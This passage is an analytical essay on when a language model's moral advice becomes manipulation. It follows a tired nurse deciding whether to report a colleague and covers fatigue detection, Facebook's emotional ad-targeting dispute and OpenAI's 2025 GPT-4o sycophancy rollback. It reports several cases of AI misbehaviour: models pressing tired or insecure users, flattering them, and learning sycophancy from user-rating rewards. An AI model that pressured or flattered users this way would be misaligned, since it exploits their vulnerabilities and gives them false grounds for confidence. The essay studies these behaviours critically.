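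Some defenders of nudges argue that because framing is unavoidable, deliberately choosing a frame can't be manipulative. This doesn't follow, because some bumping is unavoidable on a packed subway train too, yet a man who deliberately bumps his rival off the train still wrongs him. Gigerenzer also rejects the premise that framing is unavoidable. A doctor can avoid a one-sided frame by saying that 90% of patients are alive after five years and 10% are dead. In a famous experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble on saving everyone. When the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under the safe programme, most preferred the gamble. The difference disappeared when researchers stated both how many people the safe programme would save and how many would die.

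But the doctor still has to say one figure first, and a moral question has no equivalent of two percentages that add up to 100. There is always another consideration a model could mention, or another way to describe the friend. The model's choices about what to include and emphasize will inevitably influence the nurse, so it needs a way to tell respectful choices from exploitative ones. The literature suggests five tests.

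### Does the influence track reasons?

We could ask whether an influence helps someone respond to her reasons. In later work, Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the Encyclopedia describes it, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The target may then fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. If the nurse reports her friend only to prove to herself that she is good, for example, she may have done the right thing, but not for the patients' sake.

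This test follows from the trickery account, because false beliefs, excessive feelings and misdirected attention all make people respond badly to their reasons. Noggle suggests that his Mistake Account could be restated in these terms.

The best counterexamples come from Gorin's earlier paper. Jacques believes in God and thinks that life would be meaningless and not worth living if God didn't exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. One could object that Jacques had a bad reason for suicide, which James exploited, but another of Gorin's cases avoids this objection. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. They then have to leave the country before telling the lie.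 You have acted on good reasons throughout, but if you later read the plan in their journal, you could still fairly say that you had been the target of manipulation.

One repair is to apply the test to the influencer's choice of means. The would-be liar then fails, because their advice was sound only because that would win your trust. The revised test is close to Klenk's indifference account, and it may be too strict. A defence lawyer may give a jury sound arguments only because they win cases, and the jurors seem to have no complaint.

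Either version also needs an account of which reasons count. The Encyclopedia notes that reasons can be objective, subjective, moral or prudential, among others. The nurse may have a moral reason to report her friend and a prudential reason not to, and an influence that helps her respond to one could distract her from the other.

### Could the person easily resist it?

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, asks what it would take for a nudge to leave people free to choose. He thinks it isn't enough that all the options remain open. The person must also be able to resist the influence with little effort if she doesn't want to do what it encourages. She can do this if three conditions hold:

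- She is able to become aware of the pressure.
- She is able to stop herself from following the impulse it produces.
- Nothing seriously weakens these abilities, as time pressure, stress, anxiety or deference to an authority might.

A salad at eye level meets these conditions, since anyone who wants chips can walk past it. Saghai contrasts this with a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects while butterflies and happy people fill the screen. A determined viewer can concentrate on the voice, but not easily. Saghai calls such influences "behavioural prods".

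This test follows from the vulnerability account, since what mattered to Rudinow about pressure was whether this particular person could resist it.

People can resist an influence even if the influencer doesn't announce it. According to Saghai, people with settled aims tend to notice when something is pulling them the other way. De Marco and Douglas also distinguish transparency from resistibility in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. But many people who ask for moral advice have no settled aim, and Saghai accepts that his test doesn't apply to someone with no prior preference, goal or belief on the matter. The nurse has wishes, but they already conflict, so she may not notice another pull from outside.

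The test also goes wrong when something is hard to resist because it is true and important. A photograph of a patient injured because of a falsified record might stay with the nurse for days, and perhaps it should. Saghai exempts rational persuasion because people can assess the reasons a good argument gives, even though they sometimes call such an argument irresistible. It is unclear whether a photograph would qualify. We would also call some easily resisted influences manipulative. A clumsy guilt trip is still an attempt at manipulation even if a confident nurse laughs it off.

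### Would it work if the person knew how?

If the influence would stop working once the model explained what it was doing and why, it probably depended on the nurse's ignorance. Reply 4 would surely lose some of its force if the model added that it had mentioned good people because she seemed afraid that she wasn't a good person.

The test comes from the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. It doesn't follow from the trickery account, or from the vulnerability account if manipulation need not be covert. Most tricks do fail the test, because people seldom fall for a trick that someone has just explained.

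Open guilt trips, like the one Janice's father used, are the obvious counterexample. Some innocent influences fail the test. A host may laugh at a shy guest's weak joke to put him at ease, and explaining the laugh would ruin its effect.

The test therefore can't define manipulation, but it is a useful warning sign, and developers can run it. They could show some testers a reply with an explanation and others the same reply without one, then compare the two groups' decisions. The result would depend on how much the explanation revealed. For example, "I picked the most upsetting case I could find" reveals more than "I'd like you to think about the patients."

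### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Levy discusses a test, often used implicitly, of whether someone would endorse an influence if she were aware of it. This test concerns the means of influencing her, whereas Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions concern which choice she would endorse. The test allows for differences between people, since one nurse may want an adviser to appeal to her feelings and another may not. It follows from neither the trickery account nor the vulnerability account and belongs more to theories of autonomy. Still, applying the vulnerability account requires something like it to determine which traits are weaknesses. That is why it helped to ask the nurse in the morning whether she wanted to make decisions at 1 a.m.

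Levy thinks the test often gives the right answer, for example in separating indoctrination from ordinary influence. Its flaw is that people can't observe much of their own reasoning and often have mistaken theories about it. Someone who believes that feelings only distort judgment would disown the compassion that had helped her see what mattered.

People can also approve too easily. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that people can reason well while being nudged, because many heuristics are good rules and people can set them aside when they see a better way. But the designer of a nudge can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends, and looking back, they might find nothing wrong with their reasoning. The test is more demanding if the person also learns what the influencer was trying to achieve. Anyone who read the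 journal of Gorin's would-be liar would object to the advice even though it was sound, so the test would identify a case that the reasons test missed.

Another of Gorin's cases suggests that a person can endorse being manipulated. A doctor frames a decision so that a severely depressed patient will choose in line with her own considered judgment, which her depression makes difficult. She would presumably be grateful. Gorin still thinks the doctor manipulates her, though he doesn't think this is even pro tanto wrong. If he is right, the test is better at finding objectionable influence than at finding manipulation, and finding objectionable influence matters more for a moral adviser.

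### Would it work equally well for a false conclusion?

One objection to the repeated question in reply 3 was that it would have worked just as well for a bad conclusion, and we can turn this into a general test. Let *a* be the chance that a method persuades someone of a conclusion that is right, and *b* the chance that it persuades her of one that is wrong. If half the conclusions that people press by this method are right, then someone whom the method has persuaded is right with probability

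*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, this is 50%, and being persuaded tells her nothing. If *b* is only 0.2, it is 75%.

Like resistibility, this test follows from the vulnerability account, but it concerns the target's ability to judge an influence rather than to resist it. When people disagree about which moral conclusion is false, we can apply the test to the facts and ask whether the influence would have worked equally well if no patient had been in danger.

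Honest testimony is the hardest case for the view that an influence exploits a weakness if it would have worked just as well for a falsehood. If Ms Jackson's doctor truthfully tells her what is wrong with her, she will believe him, and would have believed him just as readily if he had lied. It would be absurd to say that every truthful doctor exploits his patients. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) similarly replies to a critic that people can use any way of changing minds deceptively, including argument.

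The solution is to describe the method more fully. "A doctor says so" can also persuade people of false conclusions, but "a doctor reports what he found, because he found it" can't, apart from honest mistakes. We should therefore ask whether this influencer, using this method, would have produced the same belief if the facts had been different. Truthful doctors pass this test and liars fail it. Gorin's would-be liar also passes during the two months of good advice, since his claims are true and easy to check, so the test can detect a bad method but may miss a bad purpose.

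### One disposition in two uses

Trust in a knowledgeable source can be either a capacity or a weakness. Voters who believed Republicans correcting myths about Obama's reform were responding to something that made the correction more credible. Ms Jackson's trust in her doctor was similar and just as reasonable, but Dr Rasmussin used it to mislead her about why he opposed the treatment.

A health service can use a woman's trust well or badly, depending on which figure it puts in a letter. Gigerenzer complains that health services encourage women to attend breast cancer screening by telling them that it reduces deaths from the disease by 20%. Over ten years, the reduction is from about 5 in 1,000 women to about 4 in 1,000. Both statements are true, but the second can help a woman who trusts the health service decide whether to go, while the first mainly makes the benefit look larger. Saghai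 borrows the psychologist Keith Stanovich's term "hostile" for an environment that offers heuristics few usable cues, or misleading ones. An adviser's choice of words is part of the environment in which the listener decides.

Empathy can also be either engaged or exploited. It can help someone understand how a decision will affect other people, and a fraudster can use it to raise money for a child who doesn't exist. So the difference seems to depend on how a faculty is used, not on which faculty it is. An adviser engages a disposition when he relies on it to respond to the relevant facts, and exploits it when he relies on it to respond regardless of the facts. This is close to the last of the five tests, with the method fully described. Some dispositions, such as giving in when tired, hardly ever respond to the relevant facts, so nearly any use of them to win agreement is exploitation. Compassion,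 conscience and trust can be used either way, so whether an adviser exploits them depends on how he uses them.

### Asking the nurse to picture her patients

Reply 2 can either exploit a weakness or engage a capacity. Suppose the record is a log of safety checks on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, and the nurse's friend signed for checks she hadn't done. Suppose also that about 20 in every 1,000 patients on unchecked pumps get the wrong dose. Nearly all recover within two days, and deaths are extremely rare.

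In the representative version, the model has her imagine an elderly man who gets too much painkiller, spends a night confused and frightened, and goes home two days late. It also gives the rate of such incidents, about 20 patients in 1,000. In the unrepresentative version, it has her imagine a young mother who dies on the ward while her children are asleep at home. Such a death did happen once, but the model leaves out how rare it is.

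| Test | Which account it follows from | Representative picture | Unrepresentative picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track reasons? | Trickery | Yes, if she isn't already giving the patients enough weight | No, because it makes the risk seem larger than it is |
| Could she easily resist it? | Vulnerability | Unclear | Probably not |
| Would it work if she knew how? | Neither | Yes | Less well |
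| Would she endorse it on reflection? | Neither | Probably | Probably not |
| Would it work equally well for a false conclusion? | Vulnerability | No | Yes |

An experienced nurse may learn nothing new from the representative picture. But she can know that 20 patients in 1,000 get a wrong dose without really taking in what such a night is like, and the picture brings her feelings into line with what she knows. One could object that it shows only one side, since her friend may lose her job. Whether that misleads the nurse depends on what she is already imagining. She knows her friend well and can imagine her friend's disgrace without help, while the patients may be strangers, in which case the picture corrects an imbalance. If she had been lying awake thinking about the patients, the model would do better to ask her how things might look to her friend, because the Golden Rule applies to friends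 too.

The representative picture does worst on the test of resistibility. The nurse can't easily stop caring about a frightened old man, though she can ask whether he is typical of her ward. This seems to count against the test more than against the picture. She would still care if she were told openly that the picture was meant to make her consider what a wrong dose is like for a patient, and most nurses would presumably approve of being asked to consider it. If the log had recorded something harmless, such as when someone last tidied the noticeboard, an accurate picture would contain no injured patient and would not push her towards reporting.

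The unrepresentative picture is hard to judge because it is true and relevant. A rare death can be the best reason for having a safety check. But a dead mother is easy to remember, so the nurse will probably greatly overestimate how likely such deaths are. If the model left out their rarity to produce that effect, the reply also counts as manipulation on the trickery account. Her experience with pumps may help her correct the impression, which a member of the public could hardly do, but she may remember the image longer than the correction.

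Disclosure would weaken this picture, because she would probably discount it if the model told her that it had chosen the worst case on record so that she would remember it. She might also object the next morning, even if she still thought she ought to report her friend. The last test gives the clearest result. One can imagine a way for almost any lapse in a hospital to lead to somebody's death, so a model that would use this picture could push her just as hard over a missed check that had endangered nobody.

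The model could improve the reply by saying that such deaths are extremely rare. That would correct the nurse's belief, though perhaps not her feelings, and describing the common kind of harm at similar length would be safer. But she has not yet said what her friend changed in the record, so the model can't tell whether any patient it describes is representative. It should ask what the record was for before asking her to imagine a patient.

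## What changes when the model can detect fatigue or insecurity

An adviser who can tell that someone is tired knows when a bad argument or a repeated question is most likely to work on her, and when to slow down. Language models can now infer states like this in strangers, though not very reliably.

### How well models read a user's state

If the nurse writes that she has just finished a double shift, the model has little to infer. It has more trouble with hints, especially mild ones. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) took conversations in which people sought emotional support, each labelled with the seeker's emotion, and had a language model write an extreme and a moderate version of each emotion. The same model was then given the conversation and a question based on a false assumption. Models did poorly, especially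 when the emotion was moderate, and tended to accept the assumption. Real people's messages may differ from ones rewritten by a model, but the nurse is worried and worn out rather than in despair, so her state is the kind that models handled worst. A model that had noticed her state might also abandon that conclusion if she wrote as though she were fine.

Models can also detect a sign and discount it. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) had several models screen interviews for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, then examined the missed cases to see whether the models had overlooked the evidence or weighed it differently. The two errors need different remedies. If a model detects that the nurse hasn't slept but still rates her thinking as clear because her sentences are well formed, making it more sensitive to signs of tiredness won't fix the error.

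A voice gives a program more information about a person's state. Alexa Mazur and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Family Medicine* in 2025 on a program (not a chatbot) that analyzes less than a minute of ordinary speech for signs of depression. It detected 71.3% of the people whose answers to a standard questionnaire indicated at least moderate depression, and correctly ruled it out for 73.5% of the others.

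Suppose a tiredness detector were exactly as accurate. If *p* is the share of users who are tired, the chance that a user it flags really is tired would be

0.713*p* / (0.713*p* + 0.265(1 − *p*)).

If 20% of users are tired, as might be true in the middle of the day, only 40% of those the model flags as tired would actually be tired. If 70% are tired, as might be true at 1 a.m., that share rises to 86%. The hour is therefore useful evidence of fatigue, but it can mislead in individual cases. A nurse on permanent nights may be as alert at 1 a.m. as her colleagues are at 10 a.m.

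Much of the research concerns people in serious trouble. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests models on high-risk mental health conversations, and *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) examines how they respond when users disclose that they are at high risk. A model that does well in these tests may still be bad at noticing ordinary tiredness or self-doubt, which are much more common and matter more for most moral advice.

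### Facebook and the "insecure" teenagers

The best-known dispute about a company reading its users' moods began on 1 May 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. Two of the company's Australian executives had prepared it for one of the country's four largest banks. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Handed Over Data on 'Insecure' and 'Overwhelmed' Teenagers to Advertisers*, the document described how Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "useless" or a "failure". It covered 1.9 million high school pupils, with an average age of 16, as well as students and young workers. SFist (2017) added "insecure" and "worthless" to the list, and reported that the document mentioned moments when young people "need a confidence boost".

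Facebook first announced an investigation into a "process failure" and possible disciplinary action. It then disputed the story in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), calling the article's premise misleading and denying that it had any tools for targeting users by mood. The company said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that it used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target ads. It admitted that the research had skipped its usual review.

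Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of public policy at Facebook until 2017, revived the case in 2025. In a memoir published that March, she wrote that the company had let advertisers reach vulnerable teenagers and had lied about it. Meta repeated the 2017 denial in *Sarah Wynn-Williams' New Book Of Old News* (2025). In April she testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). She said a girl who deleted a selfie might then see an advertisement for a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" (India TV, 2025). In her later written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she described emotional targeting as widespread throughout her years at the company.

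Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted internal Facebook messages in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. As staff discussed how to respond to *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether they really couldn't confirm that Facebook didn't target people by insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." According to MediaPost, the memoir also says the deputy chief privacy officer confirmed that Facebook could customize targeting based on words like "depressed".

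These messages make the public denial look much weaker, but they don't show that any particular teenager saw an advertisement because she felt worthless. Staff may have been unable to rule out such targeting because they knew it happened, or because they didn't know everything that advertisers and sales teams did. The denial could even have been literally true if Facebook had no ready-made targeting tool but its staff would set up such campaigns on request. The claim that this targeting was routine rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's testimony, which Meta disputes.

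Facebook's reply that the data was aggregated addresses a complaint about privacy better than one about exploitation. An advertiser who learned that teenagers in general felt worst on Sunday evenings could advertise to them then without knowing anything about any individual. On the vulnerability account, the advertiser would be exploiting a weakness if it chose that time because insecure people are easier to sell to. The main difference with a chatbot is that it can infer that a particular person is tired or insecure and act on that in the same conversation, without anyone buying an advertisement.

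### Why tiredness makes people easier to influence

Cholbi's 2014 argument is the most developed philosophical account of how tiredness helps manipulators. It relies on ego depletion, the supposed wearing down of self-control through use. As Brooks (2017), in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, reconstructs it, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Making choices depletes people's self-control.
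2. Depletion produces desires that keep people from recognizing their own considered judgment and acting on it.
3. Someone who controls the order in which people face choices can place a temptation where they will meet it in that state.
4. They will then often choose what that person wants, against what they would judge best on reflection.

Cholbi gives the example of a supermarket shopper who has decided to avoid chocolate and cigarettes. He would walk past them if they were near the entrance, but they are beside the till, which he reaches after an hour of comparing prices and labels. He may well have a reason for buying them, such as being tired and needing sugar, but he wouldn't accept that reason once he had recovered. Cholbi calls this "ambient manipulation" because the surroundings influence the shopper without the manipulator having to be there.

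Brooks mostly disputes Cholbi's conclusion about character, arguing that a truly temperate shopper wouldn't want the cigarettes however tired he was, and that a weak-willed one who buys them is acting in character. Brooks also notices a gap in the argument that matters more here. If depletion makes it harder to exert one's will at all, it should make people reluctant to choose anything rather than especially likely to choose badly. Cholbi fills the gap with his second step, but Brooks finds it unclear how that step works. An exhausted nurse might just close her laptop. To exploit her tiredness, a model would have to make agreeing easier than refusing, which it could do by repeating the question and pointing out that the form takes only ten minutes.

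The psychological theory is weaker than the philosophical argument. Inzlicht counted nearly 200 studies consistent with it but also reported the charge that the effect doesn't replicate. In 2016 a group of 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. One defender, in an interview on a University of Cologne website, replied that the experiment had never depleted anyone because it left out the stage in which participants form a habit they must then override. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) conceded that the theory needed updating but argued that a revised version still explained the evidence better than any alternative. Vohs then led a second test, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories tested about 3,500 people and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A short spell of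 self-control seems to weaken people very slightly, if at all, and Cholbi's supermarket example depends on a larger effect.

But the nurse has missed a night's sleep after two shifts, which is very different from an hour of shopping. In a 2016 experiment, Steven Frenda, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues had 88 people do tasks on a computer after warning them not to press the Escape key. Half then slept and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. On the first request, 50% of the sleepless participants signed, compared with 18% of the rested ones.

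The experiment supports a narrower version of Cholbi's argument without relying on ego depletion. People who have lost a night's sleep seem to be worse at resisting a request, checking what they are agreeing to, or both, and either would make them easier to exploit. However, the experiment was small, and signing a statement about a key is not a moral decision. The nurse may also have lost less sleep than the participants. A careful developer should probably treat the result as a good reason not to press tired users, but not as evidence that tired people can't think about ethics.

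### Why insecurity makes people lean on an adviser

Wynn-Williams told the senators that advertisers know people are more likely to buy things when they don't feel good about themselves. Advice seems to work similarly. In 2012, Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer reported eight experiments on anxiety and advice. Anxious participants were less confident in their own judgment, so they sought more advice and relied on it more.

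Researchers often measure such reliance as the weight a person gives to advice:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 40% chance that the false record put a patient at risk, and a model's estimate is 80%. She moves to 50% if she gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.25, and to 70% if self-doubt raises that weight to 0.75.

Relying more on advice isn't necessarily a mistake. People are sometimes right to doubt their own judgment, and a newly qualified nurse has good reason to rely heavily on someone who knows the equipment. More worryingly, anxious participants did not distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. An insecure person who relied only on good advisers would be using good judgment, but one who relies on whichever adviser is nearest has a weakness that the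 adviser can exploit.

An adviser can make this worse without lying. He could correct the nurse on small points that don't affect the decision, so that she comes to expect to be wrong. He could answer questions that she would have got right alone, which deprives her of evidence that she can. He could also explain her disagreement as a symptom and tell her that she is overthinking again because she is anxious. This is close to gaslighting, and it is hard to answer because any further objection looks like more anxiety. A company that counts how often users come back has an incentive to leave this uncorrected, since someone who doesn't trust her own judgment will need to ask again.

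The same adviser could instead use his observation that she doubts herself to reduce her reliance on him. He could ask what she thinks before giving his own view, and point out which considerations she had already identified. If she had thought of checking whether any patient used the equipment, he could tell her that this is the right thing to check, which would be both true and useful.

### Four ways to treat a tired user

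Whether an inference about a user's state is caring or exploitative therefore depends on how it is used. The document that described when teenagers felt worthless could have helped a bank time its advertisements or helped a charity decide when to staff its helpline. A model that ignores signs of tiredness and insecurity can also fail the user, because it gives her the same long answer and closing question as everyone else when she may not be able to take them in.

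Suppose a model ends its moral advice by asking whether the user would like to act now. In the nurse's case, it asks whether she wants to send the report tonight. Suppose also, as before, that everything it tells her is true and that no patient will be at greater risk by morning. There are four possibilities:

- **Unaware:** The model doesn't know she is tired and asks its usual question.
- **Business as usual:** The model has inferred that she is tired and asks its usual question anyway.
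- **Pressing:** The model has inferred that she is tired and keeps asking because she is likely to give in.
- **Suggesting delay:** The model has inferred that she is tired and suggests that she decide in the morning.

| Variant | Trickery account | Vulnerability account | Indifference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, unless training kept the question because it works on tired people | Depends on why the model asks the question |
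| Business as usual | Not manipulative, unless the model means her to make a mistake | Not manipulative, unless her tiredness is part of why it asks | Depends on why the model asks the question |
| Pressing | Manipulative only if it is meant to produce a mistake, such as acting against her own judgment | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Suggesting delay | Not manipulative, if she really can wait | Not manipulative, if the aim is to let her recover | Not manipulative, if the aim is to help her see her reasons |

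Whether the unaware model is innocent may depend on how it came to ask its question. If developers tested several closing questions and kept the one that led the most users to act, that question may have done best because it worked on people who were too tired to say no. On a functional reading, the vulnerability account could then count the question as exploitative even though the model cannot detect who is tired. The same verdict would follow more easily from Klenk's account, as it does for the website owner who keeps whichever design sells more.

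Business as usual is the most interesting variant because it seems wrong even though it isn't clearly wrong on any of the three accounts. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient is drowsy from a sedative and hands her the consent form anyway, because it is next on the list. He isn't using her drowsiness to get a signature, but he knows that her signature means less than usual. Most people would naturally call this negligence rather than manipulation. On Baron's view it could also be manipulation, if the doctor wanted the signature and was reckless about how he got it. Sunstein (2015) could support the same verdict. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he counts a statement as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and a question that sufficiently engages a rested nurse's capacity may not sufficiently engage an exhausted one's.

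Detecting that a user is tired changes what we can fairly expect of a model, even if its output stays the same. Its usual question was at worst a badly designed default before the detection, but using it afterwards is a choice to treat the user as rested. Developers who know that many people ask for moral advice late at night can't avoid that choice by building models that don't look for signs of tiredness, because they would just be making it earlier and for everyone.

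The model that presses users to decide is the clearest case of exploitation, and detecting fatigue or insecurity makes it worse in practice. The model can press only the users who are unlikely to resist, rather than pressing everyone, which would lead rested users to complain. Similarly, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users encouraged only the gullible ones.

### Whether suggesting delay is also steering

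Suggesting that the nurse wait does influence her, and it favors not reporting her friend, at least for tonight. By morning she may be calmer, but she may also be busy, have spoken to the friend, or find it easier to let the matter drop. Someone who opposed the report could recommend a good night's sleep in the hope that she would drop it. He would be using her tiredness to get her to agree to a delay, and relying on her reluctance to reopen the question afterwards.

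Steering of this kind can still be respectful. Lichtenberg (2016) distinguishes three responses to people who may choose badly: forcing them to do what is good for them, nudging them towards it, and only giving them information. A model could encourage her to wait in any of these ways. It could refuse to discuss the report until morning, leave the reporting form out of its answer so that she has to look for it, or tell her that nothing will get worse overnight and that people often judge better after sleep. The last gives her a reason she can assess and reject. Refusal is hard to justify when the model can't be sure she is tired, and leaving out the form works only if she doesn't notice.

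A good check is whether the model would still suggest waiting if she leaned the other way. If it tells tired users who want to report a colleague to sleep on it, but helps equally tired users write a message promising to keep quiet, it is using their tiredness to steer them towards silence. Testers could check this by giving a model pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user is inclined to do. The model could also make waiting less one-sided by offering to help her write down tonight what she saw and when, so that she loses less by waiting and can return to the question more easily.

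Delay is also sometimes the wrong advice. If the false record concerns a pump that a patient is using now, the nurse's tiredness is a reason to give her a simple next step, such as ringing the ward, rather than to advise waiting.

### Telling the user what the model has inferred

Arguably, a model should at least tell the nurse that it has inferred she is tired, so that she can correct it. She knows whether she has slept, and if the model acted on a hidden estimate, she would have no chance to explain that she always works nights.

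Disclosure is less effective as a protection against pressure. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to flatter, favour brands and steer them in other ways. For some participants, a separate program gave a warning when it detected such behaviour. Participants with no warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, while those warned at the moment of steering followed 53.7%. Those who also had to type a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. Warning people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

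The warnings worked even though participants rarely flagged the manipulation themselves, so a timely notice may help someone who couldn't say what was wrong. But more than half of the steered recommendations still succeeded. The warnings also came from an independent program and described the chatbot's behavior, whereas a model that tells the nurse she seems tired is describing her. She might reasonably find it more useful to hear that the model has asked her the same question four times.

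Telling a user that she seems insecure can do harm. The remark "You seem unsure of yourself" may be accurate, but it may also make her less sure of herself. If the model adds that she can rely on it, it turns the disclosure into a reason to defer to it. The model would usually do better to act on the inference by asking for her view first than to announce it. This concealment shouldn't trouble anyone, since she would presumably not mind learning why the model had asked.

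### Wrong guesses and the insult of being managed

Being told that you are too tired to decide is unpleasant even when it is true, and worse when it isn't. Suppose the nurse is wide awake and has decided, after a week's thought, to report her friend. If the model answers her short, misspelt message by suggesting that she rest, it mistakes a considered decision for a symptom of fatigue. If she writes this way because English is her second language, the model may make the same mistake every time she uses it. People whose colleagues already don't take them seriously would have particular reason to resent this.

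Sunstein thinks manipulation is an affront to people's dignity. Unwanted protection can be one too, mostly because it implies that the person isn't competent to decide, but a model can often avoid implying this. It could tell a user who seems tired that the report she wants to write can wait until morning if she would like to sleep on it, and that it will help her write it now if she prefers. Both statements are true whether or not she is tired. If the model has guessed wrongly, she loses a few seconds reading an unnecessary sentence.

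This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the less sure the model is about a user's state, the easier its response should be for the user to ignore. A detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags is accurate enough to justify offering a shorter answer or mentioning that there is no hurry, but far too inaccurate to justify withholding information or declining to help. Pressuring a tired user would be wrong even with a perfect detector, because knowing more accurately how tired she is would only make the pressure more reliable.

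## Flattery, agreement and the wish for approval

Many people ask advisers for approval and enjoy getting it, whereas nobody asks an adviser to exploit their tiredness. Approval may also leave a person's moral views unchanged. This makes it an awkward case for a theory of manipulation, since we usually think of manipulators as changing what people think or do.

A model can flatter a user while disagreeing with her. In an example from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model answers that she did what was right for her. *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues' test for language models, explains such cases with Erving Goffman's idea of face, the value people get from their image of themselves. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's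 face, either by affirming the image she wants or by avoiding anything that would challenge it.

### Whether confirming a view can be manipulation

The model's praise may have influenced the nurse even if she was leaning towards reporting her friend beforehand and still leans that way afterwards, because influence can stop someone from changing her mind. Without the praise, she might have had second thoughts by morning. Flattery can also be meant to affect something other than the opinion it flatters, as when a courtier praises the king's poems to get land. Praise from a chatbot may likewise leave a user's moral view unchanged but affect how she rates the reply and whether she comes back.

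On the trickery account, we have to find a mistake, and the likeliest one concerns evidence. Suppose the nurse is 60% confident that she ought to report, and takes the model for an independent adviser that gets such questions right 80% of the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86.

But if the model would have agreed with whatever she said, its agreement gives her no evidence, and she should have stayed at 60%. Her opinion is the same as before, but she has no grounds for her added confidence, and she falsely believes that somebody has checked it. If the praise is meant to give her that impression, it is a trick. A nurse who knows that the model agrees with everyone and enjoys the compliment anyway has made no mistake.

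On the vulnerability account, praise can manipulate a user without giving her a false belief. It does so if it works because her wish for approval makes her a worse judge of what she reads, and the model relies on that. Praise most easily counts as manipulation on Klenk's account, since a model that picks praise because it is pleasant hasn't picked it to reveal reasons.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) took something like the vulnerability view in *CogManip*, a test of 15 manipulative strategies. They listed sycophancy among those that exploit users' emotions and psychological vulnerabilities. In conversations between 13 models and a simulated user, flattering feedback was one of the three most frequent strategies, but it correlated only weakly with the user's resistance score (−0.33, compared with −0.81 for emotional blackmail). This may understate the effect of flattery, because the score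 falls when users abandon their own position, and users who hear that they are right have no need to do so.

Flattery is sometimes innocent because the person has invited it. When someone on her way to a party asks a friend how she looks, both of them know what the answer will be. This fits Greenspan's view that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. If the nurse had already decided and wanted encouragement before a difficult conversation, a model could give it on similar terms. But she asked whether she should report her friend, and people who ask that expect the answer to depend on the facts.

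### How OpenAI came to release a flatterer

Shapira and colleagues' proof shows how training on approval can make a model sycophantic. This seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Friday 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

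OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total once users' ratings count for more than a third of it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

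Before release, OpenAI's standard tests found nothing wrong, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it asked the people whom the model was flattering. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

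Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that sycophantic models may tailor their responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". When users give the thumbs-up ratings, the evaluators are the people the model advises, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. It is debatable whether OpenAI was reckless in Baron's sense. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had no release test for it, but nobody had explicitly reported sycophancy in this version.

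### How often models take the user's side

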